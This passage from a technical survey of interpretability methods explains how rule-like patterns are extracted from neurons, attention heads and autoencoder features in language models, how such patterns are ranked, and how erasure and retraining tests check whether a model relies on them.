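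2. Measure importance. Replace each remaining token in turn with a meaningless padding token. Its importance is 1 minus the ratio of the new activation to the old one. If replacing `everyone` lowers the activation from 4 to 1, its importance is 0.75. (The paper prints this ratio upside down, which would give the most important tokens large negative values.)
3. Try substitutes. DistilBERT, a small model that predicts missing words, suggests replacements for each important token, perhaps `everybody` or `nobody`. Keep each new text that still produces at least half the activation.
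4. Merge the texts. Write each one as a path that starts at the activating token and runs backwards. Important tokens stay, and every unimportant token becomes a wildcard that matches any single token. Paths with the same beginning share a branch. The end of each path stores the activation as a fraction of the neuron's maximum.
5. Predict. For each token of a new text, look for paths that match it and the tokens before it. The prediction is the highest activation stored on a matching path, or zero if none matches.

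The last step allows a test that the frequency lists of Ács and Kornai don't offer, because the patterns make predictions that can be wrong. Foote and colleagues counted a neuron as firing when its activation exceeded half its maximum. They compared Neuron to Graph with two simple baselines built from the same ten texts. The token lookup predicts from the current token alone, and the sequence lookup requires an exact match of the current token and the five before it. Precision is the share of predicted firings that are real, recall is the share of real firings that the method predicts, and F1 combines the two. Each cell of the table gives the values for Neuron to Graph, the token lookup and the sequence lookup, in that order:

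| Layer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 / 0.45 / 0.97 | 0.84 / 0.89 / 0.13 | 0.68 / 0.53 / 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.64 / 0.36 / 0.96 | 0.82 / 0.90 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.44 / 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.56 / 0.29 / 0.93 | 0.75 / 0.85 / 0.14 | 0.55 / 0.37 / 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 / 0.23 / 0.91 | 0.71 / 0.82 / 0.16 | 0.45 / 0.30 / 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.39 / 0.22 / 0.89 | 0.66 / 0.78 / 0.16 | 0.38 / 0.28 / 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.38 / 0.20 / 0.86 | 0.68 / 0.81 / 0.26 | 0.37 / 0.27 / 0.28 |

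Neuron to Graph has the best F1 in every layer, but by the last layer more than 60% of its predicted firings are wrong. Precision falls much faster than recall, so the patterns still contain most of the right tokens but no longer enough of the right context. Foote and colleagues explain that later neurons tend to respond to more abstract concepts, which appear in many words and contexts, so ten texts can't cover them. The test is also favourable because its texts come from the same top 20 as those ten. In ordinary text, where a neuron rarely fires, false alarms could be more common.

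Some behaviour doesn't fit this kind of pattern. Foote and colleagues found a neuron that seems to activate on any repeated sequence of tokens, such as the second `ab` in `ab…ab`. The rule is simple, but it requires two positions to contain the same token, whatever that token is. A wildcard can't express this, so the extracted graph is a large collection of apparently unrelated tokens. The displayed graphs also omit the wildcards, so a reader can't see how far apart the tokens have to be.

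### Wildcard patterns as a test of features

Gao and colleagues used a modified version of Neuron to Graph to measure how easily the features of different autoencoders can be explained, and they wanted to avoid explanations that are too broad. In an example they take from earlier work, a detector activates at the end of *don't stop* and *can't stop*, yet the explanation "all instances of *stop*" scores highly because it covers every activation. Finding where an explanation wrongly predicts activation requires predictions on a lot of text, which took an extreme amount of computation with GPT-4 but takes much less with wildcard patterns.

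For each feature of GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues built patterns from up to 16 activating texts and measured recall on another 16. The results varied widely. One feature's patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another's had only 0.06 and 0.05. The patterns generally fitted best when the autoencoder had many features and few were active at once. They also replaced the real feature activations with the patterns' predictions and ran the rest of GPT-2 small. This preserved more of the model's performance than an explanation based only on pairs of adjacent tokens.

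They also trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, but their wildcard-pattern results are for GPT-2 small. They chose the method for its speed and noted that it is "only able to capture very simple patterns". Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, although later work still uses their basic test of predicting where a detector is active.

### Rules from the weights of an attention head

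Neuron to Graph collects only texts that activate a neuron strongly, so it can't find what keeps the neuron inactive. If removing a token from one of these texts raises the activation, the token's importance is negative and the method turns it into a wildcard. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) also look for suppressing tokens, but they use the model's weights instead of strongly activating texts.

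Friedman and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every attention head in GPT-2 small and tried to explain each output feature u through the features in the head's input. Two numbers are needed, where d is the vector of an input feature and the W are the head's weight matrices:

- attention score of q and k = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k
- value score of k = d_kᵀ W_Vᵀ u

The attention score measures how strongly a current token with feature q attends to an earlier token with feature k. The value score measures how much that attention raises or lowers the output feature. In the first layer, the input features correspond closely to single tokens, so these scores translate into three kinds of rules about tokens:

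- A *skip-gram rule* describes activation. The feature activates on `then` if `If` occurs anywhere before it, because `then` attends to `If` and `If` has a positive value score.
- An *absence rule* describes suppression. A distractor token attracts even more attention from the current token but has a negative value score.
- A *counting rule* describes a feature that depends on how often a token occurs, or on whether one token occurs more often than another.

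The gap in a skip-gram rule can have any length, unlike a wildcard in Neuron to Graph, which stands for exactly one token. A head's attention weights always add up to one, so a distractor can suppress a feature just by drawing attention away from the token that would activate it.

In one example, a feature in the first layer activates on `com` at the end of web addresses, and its main rule is `://` … `com`. It activates on a CNBC address but not on a Twitter one. The token `twitter` barely lowers the activation directly, with a value score of −0.007 against 0.119 for `://`. But it has a higher attention score with `com` (0.097 against 0.079), so it draws attention away from `://`. Someone reading only the texts that activate the feature most would probably not notice that Twitter addresses were missing.

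### A suppressing token at work

An example with invented values shows how this goes wrong for a list of activating tokens. Suppose that `com` gives `://` four times as much attention as it gives an ordinary token, and gives `twitter` twelve times as much. The feature is active if the attention to `://` minus 0.1 times the attention to `twitter` exceeds 0.3.

In `http :// example . com`, the relative amounts are 1, 4, 1, 1 and 1, so `://` receives 4/8 of the attention and the total is 0.5. If `twitter`, with a relative amount of 12, replaces `example`, the amounts add up to 19. The share of `://` falls to 4/19 = 0.21, and the total falls to 0.21 − 0.1 × 12/19 = 0.15.

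| Text | Total | Feature | Prediction from `://` … `com` | Prediction with `twitter` as suppressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `example . com` | 0 | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| `http :// example . com` | 0.50 | active | active | active |
| `http :// twitter . com` | 0.15 | inactive | active (wrong) | inactive |
| `http :// example . org` twice, then `http :// twitter . com` | 0.31 | active | active | inactive (wrong) |

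The activating rule fails on the third text because both of its tokens are present. Adding "unless `twitter` occurs" corrects this. But the suppressing rule fails on the last text, where three copies of `://` attract enough attention to outweigh one `twitter`. Competition between activating and suppressing tokens can therefore produce a counting rule, since a correct description would have to compare how many times each token occurs.

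### How many features the rules describe

Friedman and colleagues examined 100 features from each attention head. The autoencoder for the head's input has 24,576 features, so there are about 600 million possible pairs of a current and an earlier feature. They used the features' scores to narrow these to 10,000 pairs per output feature, then ranked the pairs either by the product of the two scores or by how strongly each pair influenced the output feature on a small set of texts. Ranking by influence found more of the activations with fewer rules, but at lower precision.

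| Rule | How many features | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | A majority, with about 100 rules each | Good in early layers, worse in later ones |
| Absence | Over a quarter of features in the first layer according to the abstract, over a third according to the introduction, and a majority overall | Activation is lower when the distractor is present |
| Counting | A few examples | Not measured |

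The skip-gram test checks only whether a rule list can predict if a feature is active or inactive, with equal numbers of both cases. A list that always predicted "active" would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The active cases are the texts with the highest activations, and the inactive ones are random texts that rarely resemble them. As Friedman and colleagues acknowledge, this favours recall over precision. A rule list can do well without the Twitter exception because few random texts contain a Twitter address. Friedman and colleagues also set precision to 1 whenever a list predicts no activation, which inflates the precision of very short lists.

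A hundred rules are also a lot to read. The `If` … `then` feature is simple, since a single pair explains most of its behaviour. Another feature activates in texts about cars, and its highest-scoring pairs include `vehicle` with `sober`, `cruise` and `accelerate`, but none of the current tokens in the displayed pairs occurs in the three top texts shown for the feature. Pairs with high scores in the weights may be rare in real text, so a short excerpt from the list can mislead readers about what usually activates the feature.

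The figures for absence rules count the features that have a distractor, whether or not it suppresses them in practice. Friedman and colleagues took the strongest skip-gram pair for each feature and looked for any input feature with a higher attention score and a negative value score. With 24,576 candidates, this condition is easy to meet. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that contained the pair also contained the distractor, and the average activation was lower in these texts.

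Friedman and colleagues then added copies of the distractor token to the beginning of activating texts and measured the effect in the first layer. The activation fell further with each added copy, which is much better evidence of suppression than the weights alone. However, any added token takes up some attention and shifts the positions of the others, so a comparison with neutral words would be needed to isolate the distractor's effect. They don't report how much the absence rules improve the predictions.

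The evidence for counting is weaker still. In the example, a first-layer feature activates more strongly when *games* occurs repeatedly. The word appears four, three, two and two times in the four clearest texts, with activations of 0.79, 0.63, 0.58 and 0.51, respectively. That fits a counting rule, but the texts also differ in length and topic. Adding copies of *games* to a fixed text, as in the experiment with distractors, would test the rule directly.

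The method works best in the first layer. Later layers receive features produced by earlier rules, so a complete description would need rules that build on other rules and would have to cover the feed-forward layers in between. Friedman and colleagues also assume that the same input features determine both where a head attends and what it passes on. This assumption fails for an output feature that activates after any adjective, because the head attends by position but its output depends on the word class of the token it attends to.

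Despite these limits, absence rules capture something that lists of activating tokens omit. Similarly, a list of positive letters omitted the stem of *gusta* in Godin and colleagues' Spanish tagger.

### Newer methods and larger models

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and later studies have covered larger models, mostly with simpler or less exact patterns. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes features of GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with two billion parameters. Its patterns can contain exact strings, all forms of a word, or whole categories such as colours, and can specify a context, alternatives and optional parts. For example, `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` stands for a time followed by "p.m.". The language model GPT-4o-mini writes each pattern after seeing ten texts that activate the feature.

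These patterns were about as accurate as descriptions in plain English and shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 139 and 55 for two standard methods. They were also more consistent. When Boggust and colleagues repeated the procedure with different texts for the same feature, it produced an identical pattern 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the plain descriptions, though most comparisons still gave different patterns. Because a category like "colour" has no fixed list of members, a language model must decide what matches, which makes the patterns less exact than those from Neuron to Graph. Later layers needed longer and more abstract patterns, which agrees with the decline that Foote and colleagues found.

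Simple patterns may fit autoencoder features partly because of how researchers train autoencoders. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in a common GPT-2 small autoencoder mainly reproduce frequent single tokens, and that almost 70% mainly reproduce frequent token pairs. Some short sequences occur over a million times more often than others in the training text, so memorising them greatly reduces the autoencoder's training error. A list of such features therefore partly reflects base rates, as a list of common suffixes does. Dooms and Wilhelm added a table that supplies a standard vector for every token, so the features can represent other things. Fewer than 5% of the new features activated on any single token. The table also improved reconstruction in a small test on Pythia 1.4B.

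In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched 3.9 million features in six models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma-2-9B, for features that respond to just one word and its variants, the simplest kind of pattern. Such features are rare. They found 364 among the 294,912 features of GPT-2 small, 91% of them in the first layer, and their figures imply only about 23 among the 688,128 features of Gemma-2-9B. The published shares of 1.48% and 0.14% are higher because they divide the total for all layers by the number of features in one layer. These results are compatible with those of Dooms and Wilhelm, who counted features that common tokens activate, even if other tokens do too.

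The count also depends on the autoencoder and the search method, so a low number of simple patterns may reflect these tools more than the language model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same search found almost nothing, which Cho and colleagues attribute to a conversion that had changed the autoencoder's activation values. A second search, which ignored activations and compared the features' vectors with the token vectors, found 2,872 single-token features across 32 layers.

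In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied models including Gemma-3-12B. They selected features that were more active in texts with step-by-step reasoning than in other texts, which other researchers might therefore call "reasoning features". For each feature, they ranked single tokens, pairs and triples by average activation, then inserted the highest-ranked ones into texts without any reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of the features became active. For these features, a short list of tokens such as *wait* or *but* is a better description than "reasoning". However, the test makes a positive result fairly easy, because they classified each feature by its strongest response to several ways of inserting tokens.

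A model's features can reflect spelling even if the model doesn't process text letter by letter. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) studies sets of tokens that share a property and uses Claude Haiku 5.5 to describe each set in at most 20 words, for example "starts with b". This is the counterpart of `^b` in a character model. To prevent a vague rule from succeeding, the tokens outside the set have similar lengths and frequencies to those inside, and the model that applies the rule to new tokens is given only the rule and those tokens. In some of the sparser autoencoders, the features most closely tied to a letter activated on only 9% to 70% of the tokens that start with it. For such a feature, "starts with b" would be a plausible description with many exceptions.

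Friedman and colleagues' test lacks inactive texts that resemble active ones. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) includes such texts when it tests whether features detect 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as *social security*. Of the 3,200 texts for each phrase, half contain the phrase, a quarter contain only the first word and a quarter contain only the second. A feature that responds to every *security* would look perfect against random texts, but in this test it also responds to the quarter of texts that contain *security* without *social*.

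## Ranking the extracted patterns

These methods extract more patterns than anyone can read, so researchers rank them and publish the top of the list. The ranking measure determines which patterns they publish, because a pattern can come first by one measure and last by another. Ács and Kornai ranked subwords by number of matches, Schwartz and colleagues ranked phrases by match score, and Godin and colleagues ranked letters by contribution.

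### Five measures

In the table, N(s) is the number of words that contain the subword s, and M(s) is the number of words in which a pattern matches it:

| Measure | Formula | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Match count | M(s) | Common subwords, and therefore short ones |
| Highest match score | Maximum over all words of score(s) | Extreme cases, even if they are rare |
| Matches per occurrence | M(s) / N(s) | Rare subwords, which can reach 100% by luck |
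| Association with an output class | H(Y) − Σ P(b) H(Y given b) | Patterns that accompany the class, whether or not the model uses them |
| Contribution | v(all patterns) − v(all except p) | Patterns that no other pattern duplicates |

The first three measures rank subwords. Association and contribution rank patterns, each of which may match many subwords.

Match counts describe what the patterns respond to in ordinary text, but they are a poor guide to importance. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) compared how often autoencoder features activate with whether they affect the output, using 20 autoencoders of four types. The overall correlation was 0.24. In three of the four types it was negative, between −0.70 and −0.10, so rare features were more likely to affect the output. The fourth type had a correlation of 0.74, but its design ties how often a feature activates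 to how strongly it activates, and the measure of importance is sensitive to activation strength.

Ranking by the highest score lets one unusual word decide the order. Averaging the scores only partly solves this, because a token with a single large spike can still rank high. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) ranked the tokens that activate each unit of a network in two ways, by average activation and by average rank within each context. The two top-eight lists overlapped by 63% in a conventional network.

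*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) measures association using information gain. The method divides a neuron's activations into eight ranges and calculates how much knowing the range reduces uncertainty about the class. Suppose that half of 1,000 verbs are past forms, so the uncertainty is 1 bit, and that a pattern scores high in 250 of the verbs, all of them past forms. A third of the other 750 verbs are past forms, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty for that group. The gain is 1 − 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.31 bits. It would be just as large if the later layers ignored the pattern, because the calculation doesn't involve changing the model.

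The inputs that activate a detector can differ greatly from its effect on the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) identified the 20 tokens that each autoencoder feature promotes most directly in the output. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20. Its output score measures how much one of the 20 rises in the model's predictions when the researchers amplify the feature. One feature in a Gemma-2 model activates on *primary* and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Another promotes *hair* and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Features rarely scored high on both. The input score is narrower than its name suggests, because a feature that reliably activates on one word but promotes another also gets 0.

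### A worked example

Suppose that a model labels 1,000 words and that each of three subwords has its own pattern. The numbers are invented:

| Subword | Occurrences | Matches | Matches per occurrence | Outputs that change without the pattern | Changes per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `s$` | 400 | 200 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.05 |
| `ing$` | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 72 | 0.80 |
| `at` | 150 | 60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

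Ranking by count gives `s$`, `ing$`, `at`. Ranking by matches per occurrence and ranking by changed outputs both give `ing$`, `s$`, `at`, but this agreement is a coincidence. If removing the pattern for `at` changed 60 outputs instead of none, `at` would rank above `s$` by changed outputs but stay third by the other two measures. The rates of matches per occurrence for `s$` and `at` are also close, so one can't tell from them that the pattern for `s$` has a small effect and the pattern for `at` has none.

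Removing a pattern can make some outputs right and others wrong. If the pattern for `s$` causes errors in some words, removing it corrects those errors, and a count of changed outputs includes the corrections. It is therefore useful to report separately how many outputs become wrong and how many become right.

Dividing by the number of occurrences is the simplest correction for base rates, but it overrates rare subwords. A subword with two occurrences and two matches scores 1.00, ahead of `ing$`. One remedy is to rank by the lower end of a confidence interval. With the 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, two matches out of two score 0.34 and 90 out of 100 score 0.83.

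The rate also needs a comparison with chance. With its boundary markers, an eight-letter word has ten symbols and so nine pairs of adjacent symbols. A pattern that picked a pair at random would match `at` in about 11% of the words that contain it, so 40% is well above chance for a single pattern. But Ács and Kornai's model has 40 patterns that normally match two symbols. If a match by any of them counts, at least one random pick would match `at` in 99% of those words, and nearly every two-letter subword would get a high rate.

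### Precision and recall

A subword that ranks high may still describe only part of what a pattern detects. To check this, treat the subword s as a prediction that the pattern's score will exceed some threshold in the words that contain s and in no others:

- precision = words with s and a high score / all words with s
- recall = words with s and a high score / all words with a high score
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

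Suppose that the pattern for `ing$` scores high in 120 words, including 90 of the 100 that end in *-ing*. If the ending is used to predict a high score, precision is 0.90 (90 of 100) and recall is 0.75 (90 of 120). The other 30 high-scoring words show that the pattern also responds to something else. A threshold is needed to define a high score, because a SoPa pattern has a best match in all 1,000 words. The same formulas can measure how well a high pattern score predicts a label in the model's output. Precision is then the share of high-scoring words that receive the label, and recall is the share of words with the label that score high.

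Precision alone favours descriptions that are too specific, and recall alone favours those that are too general. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that activates on pictures of pets. In a set of two dogs, a cat and three animals that aren't pets, the description "dog" has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.67, while "animal" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.5.

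Oikarinen and colleagues tested which measures detect both faults by taking correct descriptions and randomly halving or doubling the number of positive labels. A good measure should give the altered description a lower score. Of 18 measures, only five reliably did so in both tests: F1, the Jaccard index, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Accuracy failed because most detectors are inactive on most inputs. If a subword occurs in 10 of 1,000 words, for example, predicting that it never occurs is 99% accurate.

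The choice of test words matters too. Correlation detected the added labels in nearly every case when Oikarinen and colleagues sampled inputs evenly, but in only about 60% of cases when half the sample was strongly activating inputs. The second sampling method is common and can hide bad explanations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even for the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 itself rated as well explained, the explanations had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50.

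### Filtering out accidental matches

The thresholds that Jacovi and colleagues used to separate deliberate matches from accidental ones rest on precision, which they call *purity*. A filter's class identity is the class for which its score has the largest weight in the final layer. For a threshold t:

purity(t) = texts that score at least t and receive the filter's class / all texts that score at least t

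Their threshold, described earlier, is the lowest t with a purity of 0.75.

This filtering has to come before counting. Suppose the pattern for `ed` from the earlier example matches `ed` in 100 of 1,000 words and `es` in 150 others that have no better match. A raw count would then rank `es` first. Deleting `es` from the finished list would be unsafe, because another pattern may specifically match `es`, and the two patterns' counts can't be separated once they have been added together.

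Whether 0.75 is a suitable purity threshold depends on how common each class is. Jacovi and colleagues worked with two classes of equal size, where a useless filter has a purity of about 0.5. If 82% of words receive the same tag, a useless pattern for that tag already exceeds 0.75, and the threshold removes nothing. For a tag that 2% of words receive, 0.75 may be impossibly strict. Dividing purity by the tag's base rate makes the values easier to compare. Jacovi and colleagues also note that each filter agrees less with the final decision when a network has many filters. SoPa Seq2seq's patterns have no class identity of this kind, because their scores feed an LSTM decoder instead of a single linear layer.

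Even after filtering, the matches of one filter can belong to several families, such as *am so grateful* and *go wrong* in the business-review filter. Jacovi and colleagues found these families with mean shift clustering, which looks for dense regions and doesn't need the number of groups in advance. In that filter, the average scores of the three words are 0.75, 1.97 and 2.79 in the first family, and 2.87, 2.17 and 0.12 in the second. Ranking each family separately prevents a larger one from filling the whole list.

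Jacovi and colleagues also looked for *negative n-grams*, runs of n words that differ by one word from a high-scoring run but fall below the threshold. One filter gives *'m really pleased* a score of 9.50 and *'m not pleased* only 4.24, because *not* scores −3.40 in the position where *really* scores 1.86. The most informative cases are phrases that would pass the threshold without the negative score, because the filter is actively excluding them. SoPa's sigmoid scores can't be negative, but a single factor close to zero similarly lowers the whole product. A list for a soft pattern could therefore also include the letters that most reduce the score of an otherwise good match.

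### Merging nested entries

One ending can take up several places in a list. Ács and Kornai's English list for analysis contains `d$`, `ed` and `ed$`, which can all match in *walked*. Splitting an ending's matches among several entries can also push each entry below a less frequent ending that has only one.

Merging works best word by word, using the positions of matches instead of their spelling. In `^walked$`, `ed` covers symbols 6 and 7, `d$` covers 7 and 8, and `ed$` covers 6 to 8. The two shorter matches lie inside the longest one, so the merged count includes only `ed$` and counts it once. The `ed` at the start of *editing* remains a separate entry. So does the French `s$` in *chantes* ("you sing"), even though the `s$` in *chantons* ("we sing") is merged into `ns$`. Merging all overlapping matches would go too far, because `lk`, `ke` and `ed` would join into a chain that covers half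 of `^walked$`.

Keeping the longest match assumes that it describes the detectors best, which F1 can check. Suppose that these patterns, taken as a group, score high in 100 of 1,000 words:

| Label | Occurrences | With a high score | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `d$` | 150 | 98 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| `ed` | 140 | 96 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| `ed$` | 110 | 95 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
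| `ked$` | 20 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.32 |

Ranking by recall alone would put `d$` first, and ranking by precision alone would put `ked$` first, but ranking by F1 puts `ed$` first. The backward tree that Foote and colleagues use for tokens would make these patterns easy to compare, because all three would be on the same branch.

### Leaving out one pattern

To measure contribution in SoPa, Schwartz and colleagues leave out one pattern at a time:

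1. Read the text once and store the k match scores.
2. Set the score of pattern p to zero and rerun the perceptron, the small network that turns the scores into a label.
3. Record the contribution of p, which is the original class score minus the new one.
4. Repeat this for all k patterns, then display the best-matching phrases of the patterns with the largest contributions.

This takes little compute because only the perceptron has to run again. In a review that praises a film's final scene but mentions a "seemingly opaque story", the method marks *opaque story* as the strongest evidence against a positive label. To rank patterns over a whole dataset, one can count the labels that change or average the absolute values of the contributions, since positive and negative values would otherwise cancel out.

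Zero is not always a neutral replacement. In the earlier example, the pattern for `ed` scores 0.72 in *walked* and 0.09 in *bakes*, so zero is lower than its score in either word. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020), a study of image networks, replaces a filter's output with its average over many images. If a fifth of all words score 0.72 and the rest 0.09, the average is 0.22. Using 0.22 lowers the score in *walked* and raises it in *bakes*, so the contribution measures how much better the model does with the word's own score than with the average.

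In a language model, the measured effect of removing a feature also depends on the token at which researchers remove it, usually the one where the feature activates most strongly. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) trained six autoencoders from the same starting values, so that each feature had a counterpart in the other five. For Gemma-2-2B, a feature and its counterpart in any other autoencoder activated most strongly at the same token in only 13.9% of cases. Differences between autoencoders accounted for 7.6% of the variance in measured effect when Noël used each autoencoder's own strongest tokens, and practically none when Noël measured all six at the same tokens. Researchers who rank features by contribution should therefore report the tokens and inputs they used.

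### Patterns that duplicate each other

Leave-one-out understates a pattern's contribution if another pattern can replace it. Suppose that patterns A and B both detect `ing$`, that either is enough to produce 72 correct outputs, and that pattern C is responsible for ten others. Removing only A or only B loses none of the 72, while removing C loses ten, so leave-one-out ranks C above both.

| Removed | Correct outputs lost | Shapley value |
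|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 36 |
| B | 0 | 36 |
| C | 10 | 10 |
| A and B | 72 | 72 (sum) |

Leave-one-out ranks C first and gives A and B no credit. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, describe the same failure whenever two representations play the same role and the model needs only one. Imperfect copies lose part of their credit. In a test with two equally noisy copies of one signal, *TempShap* (2026) found that leave-one-out credited the pair with about half of its joint value.

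Duplicates occur in trained models. Foote and colleagues compared the extracted graphs of all neurons in their six-layer transformer and found 60 pairs that shared more than 90% of both their activating and their context tokens. One pair, with neurons in layers 1 and 4, had identical graphs. Sixty pairs is few among 18,432 neurons, but the strict criterion would miss any detectors that carry the same information while matching different tokens.

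Removing A and B together reveals their joint effect, but this requires knowing which patterns to group. With 120 patterns, as in SoPa Seq2seq, there are 7,140 pairs and 280,840 groups of three. Grouping patterns whose scores rise and fall together, then removing one group at a time, is more practical. Similar spelling is a less reliable guide, because a pattern for `ng` can duplicate one for `g$`.

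Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit without predefined groups. Imagine adding the patterns to an empty model one by one. A pattern's Shapley value is the average improvement it brings over all possible orders:

φ(p) = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders of [v(patterns before p, plus p) − v(patterns before p)]

Here n is the number of patterns and v measures performance, such as the number of correct outputs. In half of the orders, A comes before B and adds 72 correct outputs. In the other half, it adds none, so A's value is 36. The values of all patterns add up to the total improvement over the empty model.

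The exact calculation requires a result for every subset of patterns, and 120 patterns have about 10³⁶ subsets, so researchers sample random orders of the patterns instead. Ghorbani and Zou also stopped sampling a filter once it was clearly inside or outside the top k, which cut the samples for most filters from around 100,000 to under 10,000. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same strategy. In SoPa, each sample requires only another run of the perceptron, but in SoPa Seq2seq the decoder must regenerate the whole output.

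Ghorbani and Zou applied this to Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters. Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. Removing filters by Shapley value also disrupted the recognition of a single class, such as zebras, more than removing them by leave-one-out or by the size of their response. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) similarly compares rankings by masking the top 1% of neurons from each and an equal number of random ones. The same comparison would be easy to run on a list of subword patterns.

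The relevance of a Shapley value depends on the quantity it divides. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that attention flow, a measure calculated from attention weights, gives Shapley values within a layer. These values divide the total flow of attention, not the correctness of the output.

Even with a suitable quantity, a pattern can have a high Shapley value when the model does not need it. *MinShap* (2026) points out that a feature can have a positive value even if it adds no information to the others. A and B each have a value of 36, but a developer could delete either one without losing any correct outputs. The leave-one-out value of zero is the right number for that decision, as long as the developer recalculates it before deleting the second pattern.

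## Testing whether the model relies on a pattern

Removing a pattern from inside a model can understate its importance, because a duplicate pattern may still match the same letters. Erasing the matched letters from the input avoids this problem, because no pattern for `ing$` can match once *-ing* is gone. Erasure also needs only the model's outputs, so it is a sensible first test. Substituting other letters, building a surrogate from the patterns and retraining the model all take more work, but they can answer questions that erasure leaves open.

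### Erasing the matched letters

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define two measures that have become standard. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted label for the input x, and let r be the part of the input that an explanation highlights:

- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)
- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A high comprehensiveness means that the model needs r. Sufficiency runs the other way, and a value near zero means that r alone is enough. Suppose that a tagger labels *walked* as a past form with a probability of 0.96. With invented values for the altered inputs, two highlights compare as follows:

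| Highlight | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability from it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ed` | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| `lk` | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

Here `ed` passes both tests and `lk` fails both, so the label depends on `ed` and hardly at all on `lk`. Results are harder to interpret when a pattern passes only one test. In *slept*, both the final `t` and the single *e* (*slep*, not *sleep*) mark the past, so erasing `t` may change little even if `t` alone is enough for the label. If the label depends on the stem and the ending together, as it might for *embed*, erasing either lowers the probability, but neither alone restores it.

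Sufficiency also depends on the model's default answer. If the tagger labels even an empty input as past with a probability of 0.90, any two letters will look sufficient. For this reason, DeYoung and colleagues also report scores for random highlights. Their benchmark consists of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label. The table shows two of them, film reviews and FEVER, where the model checks a claim against a text. LIME is a method that deletes words at random and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. The scores are averages over highlights of different sizes, from the top 1% to the top 50% of tokens:

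| Dataset | Highlights from | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| | LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| | Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| FEVER | Attention | 0.235 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| | LIME | 0.291 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| | Random | 0.244 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

In the film reviews, attention best matches human judgments, but LIME finds words that affect the model's output more. On FEVER, attention does no better than random highlights, which can't be seen from the attention scores alone. LIME has some advantage because it is fitted using the same kind of deletion as the test.

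A model such as SoPa Seq2seq outputs a whole sequence, so there is no single label probability to track. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes two simpler measures that would suit it better. The first is whether the output changes when the most important token is removed, and the second is what fraction of the tokens must be removed before it changes.

### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

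The probability may drop because the model has lost evidence, or because the remaining input is so unlike its training data that its output means little. The second problem affects some subwords more than others. Deleting `ed` from *walked* leaves *walk*, an ordinary verb form with a different tag. Deleting `kba` from *ablakban* leaves *ablan*, which isn't a Hungarian word, so comparing `kba` with `ban` (which leaves *ablak*) is not entirely fair. Replacing the letters with a placeholder keeps the others in position, but a placeholder that never occurred in training still has its random initial vector.

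*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how large this effect can be in image classification. Replacing a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with an average colour cut a network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the fall came from the unfamiliar input rather than from missing information.

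They propose to retrain after every erasure, a procedure they call ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Calculate the importance of every pixel in every training and test image.
2. Replace the most important share of each image's pixels with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat with several random starts.

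Hooker and colleagues used artificial data to show the benefit of retraining. Only four of the 16 features carried information about the label, and the researchers deliberately ranked these four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the top-ranked features, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until they had removed all 12 useless features.

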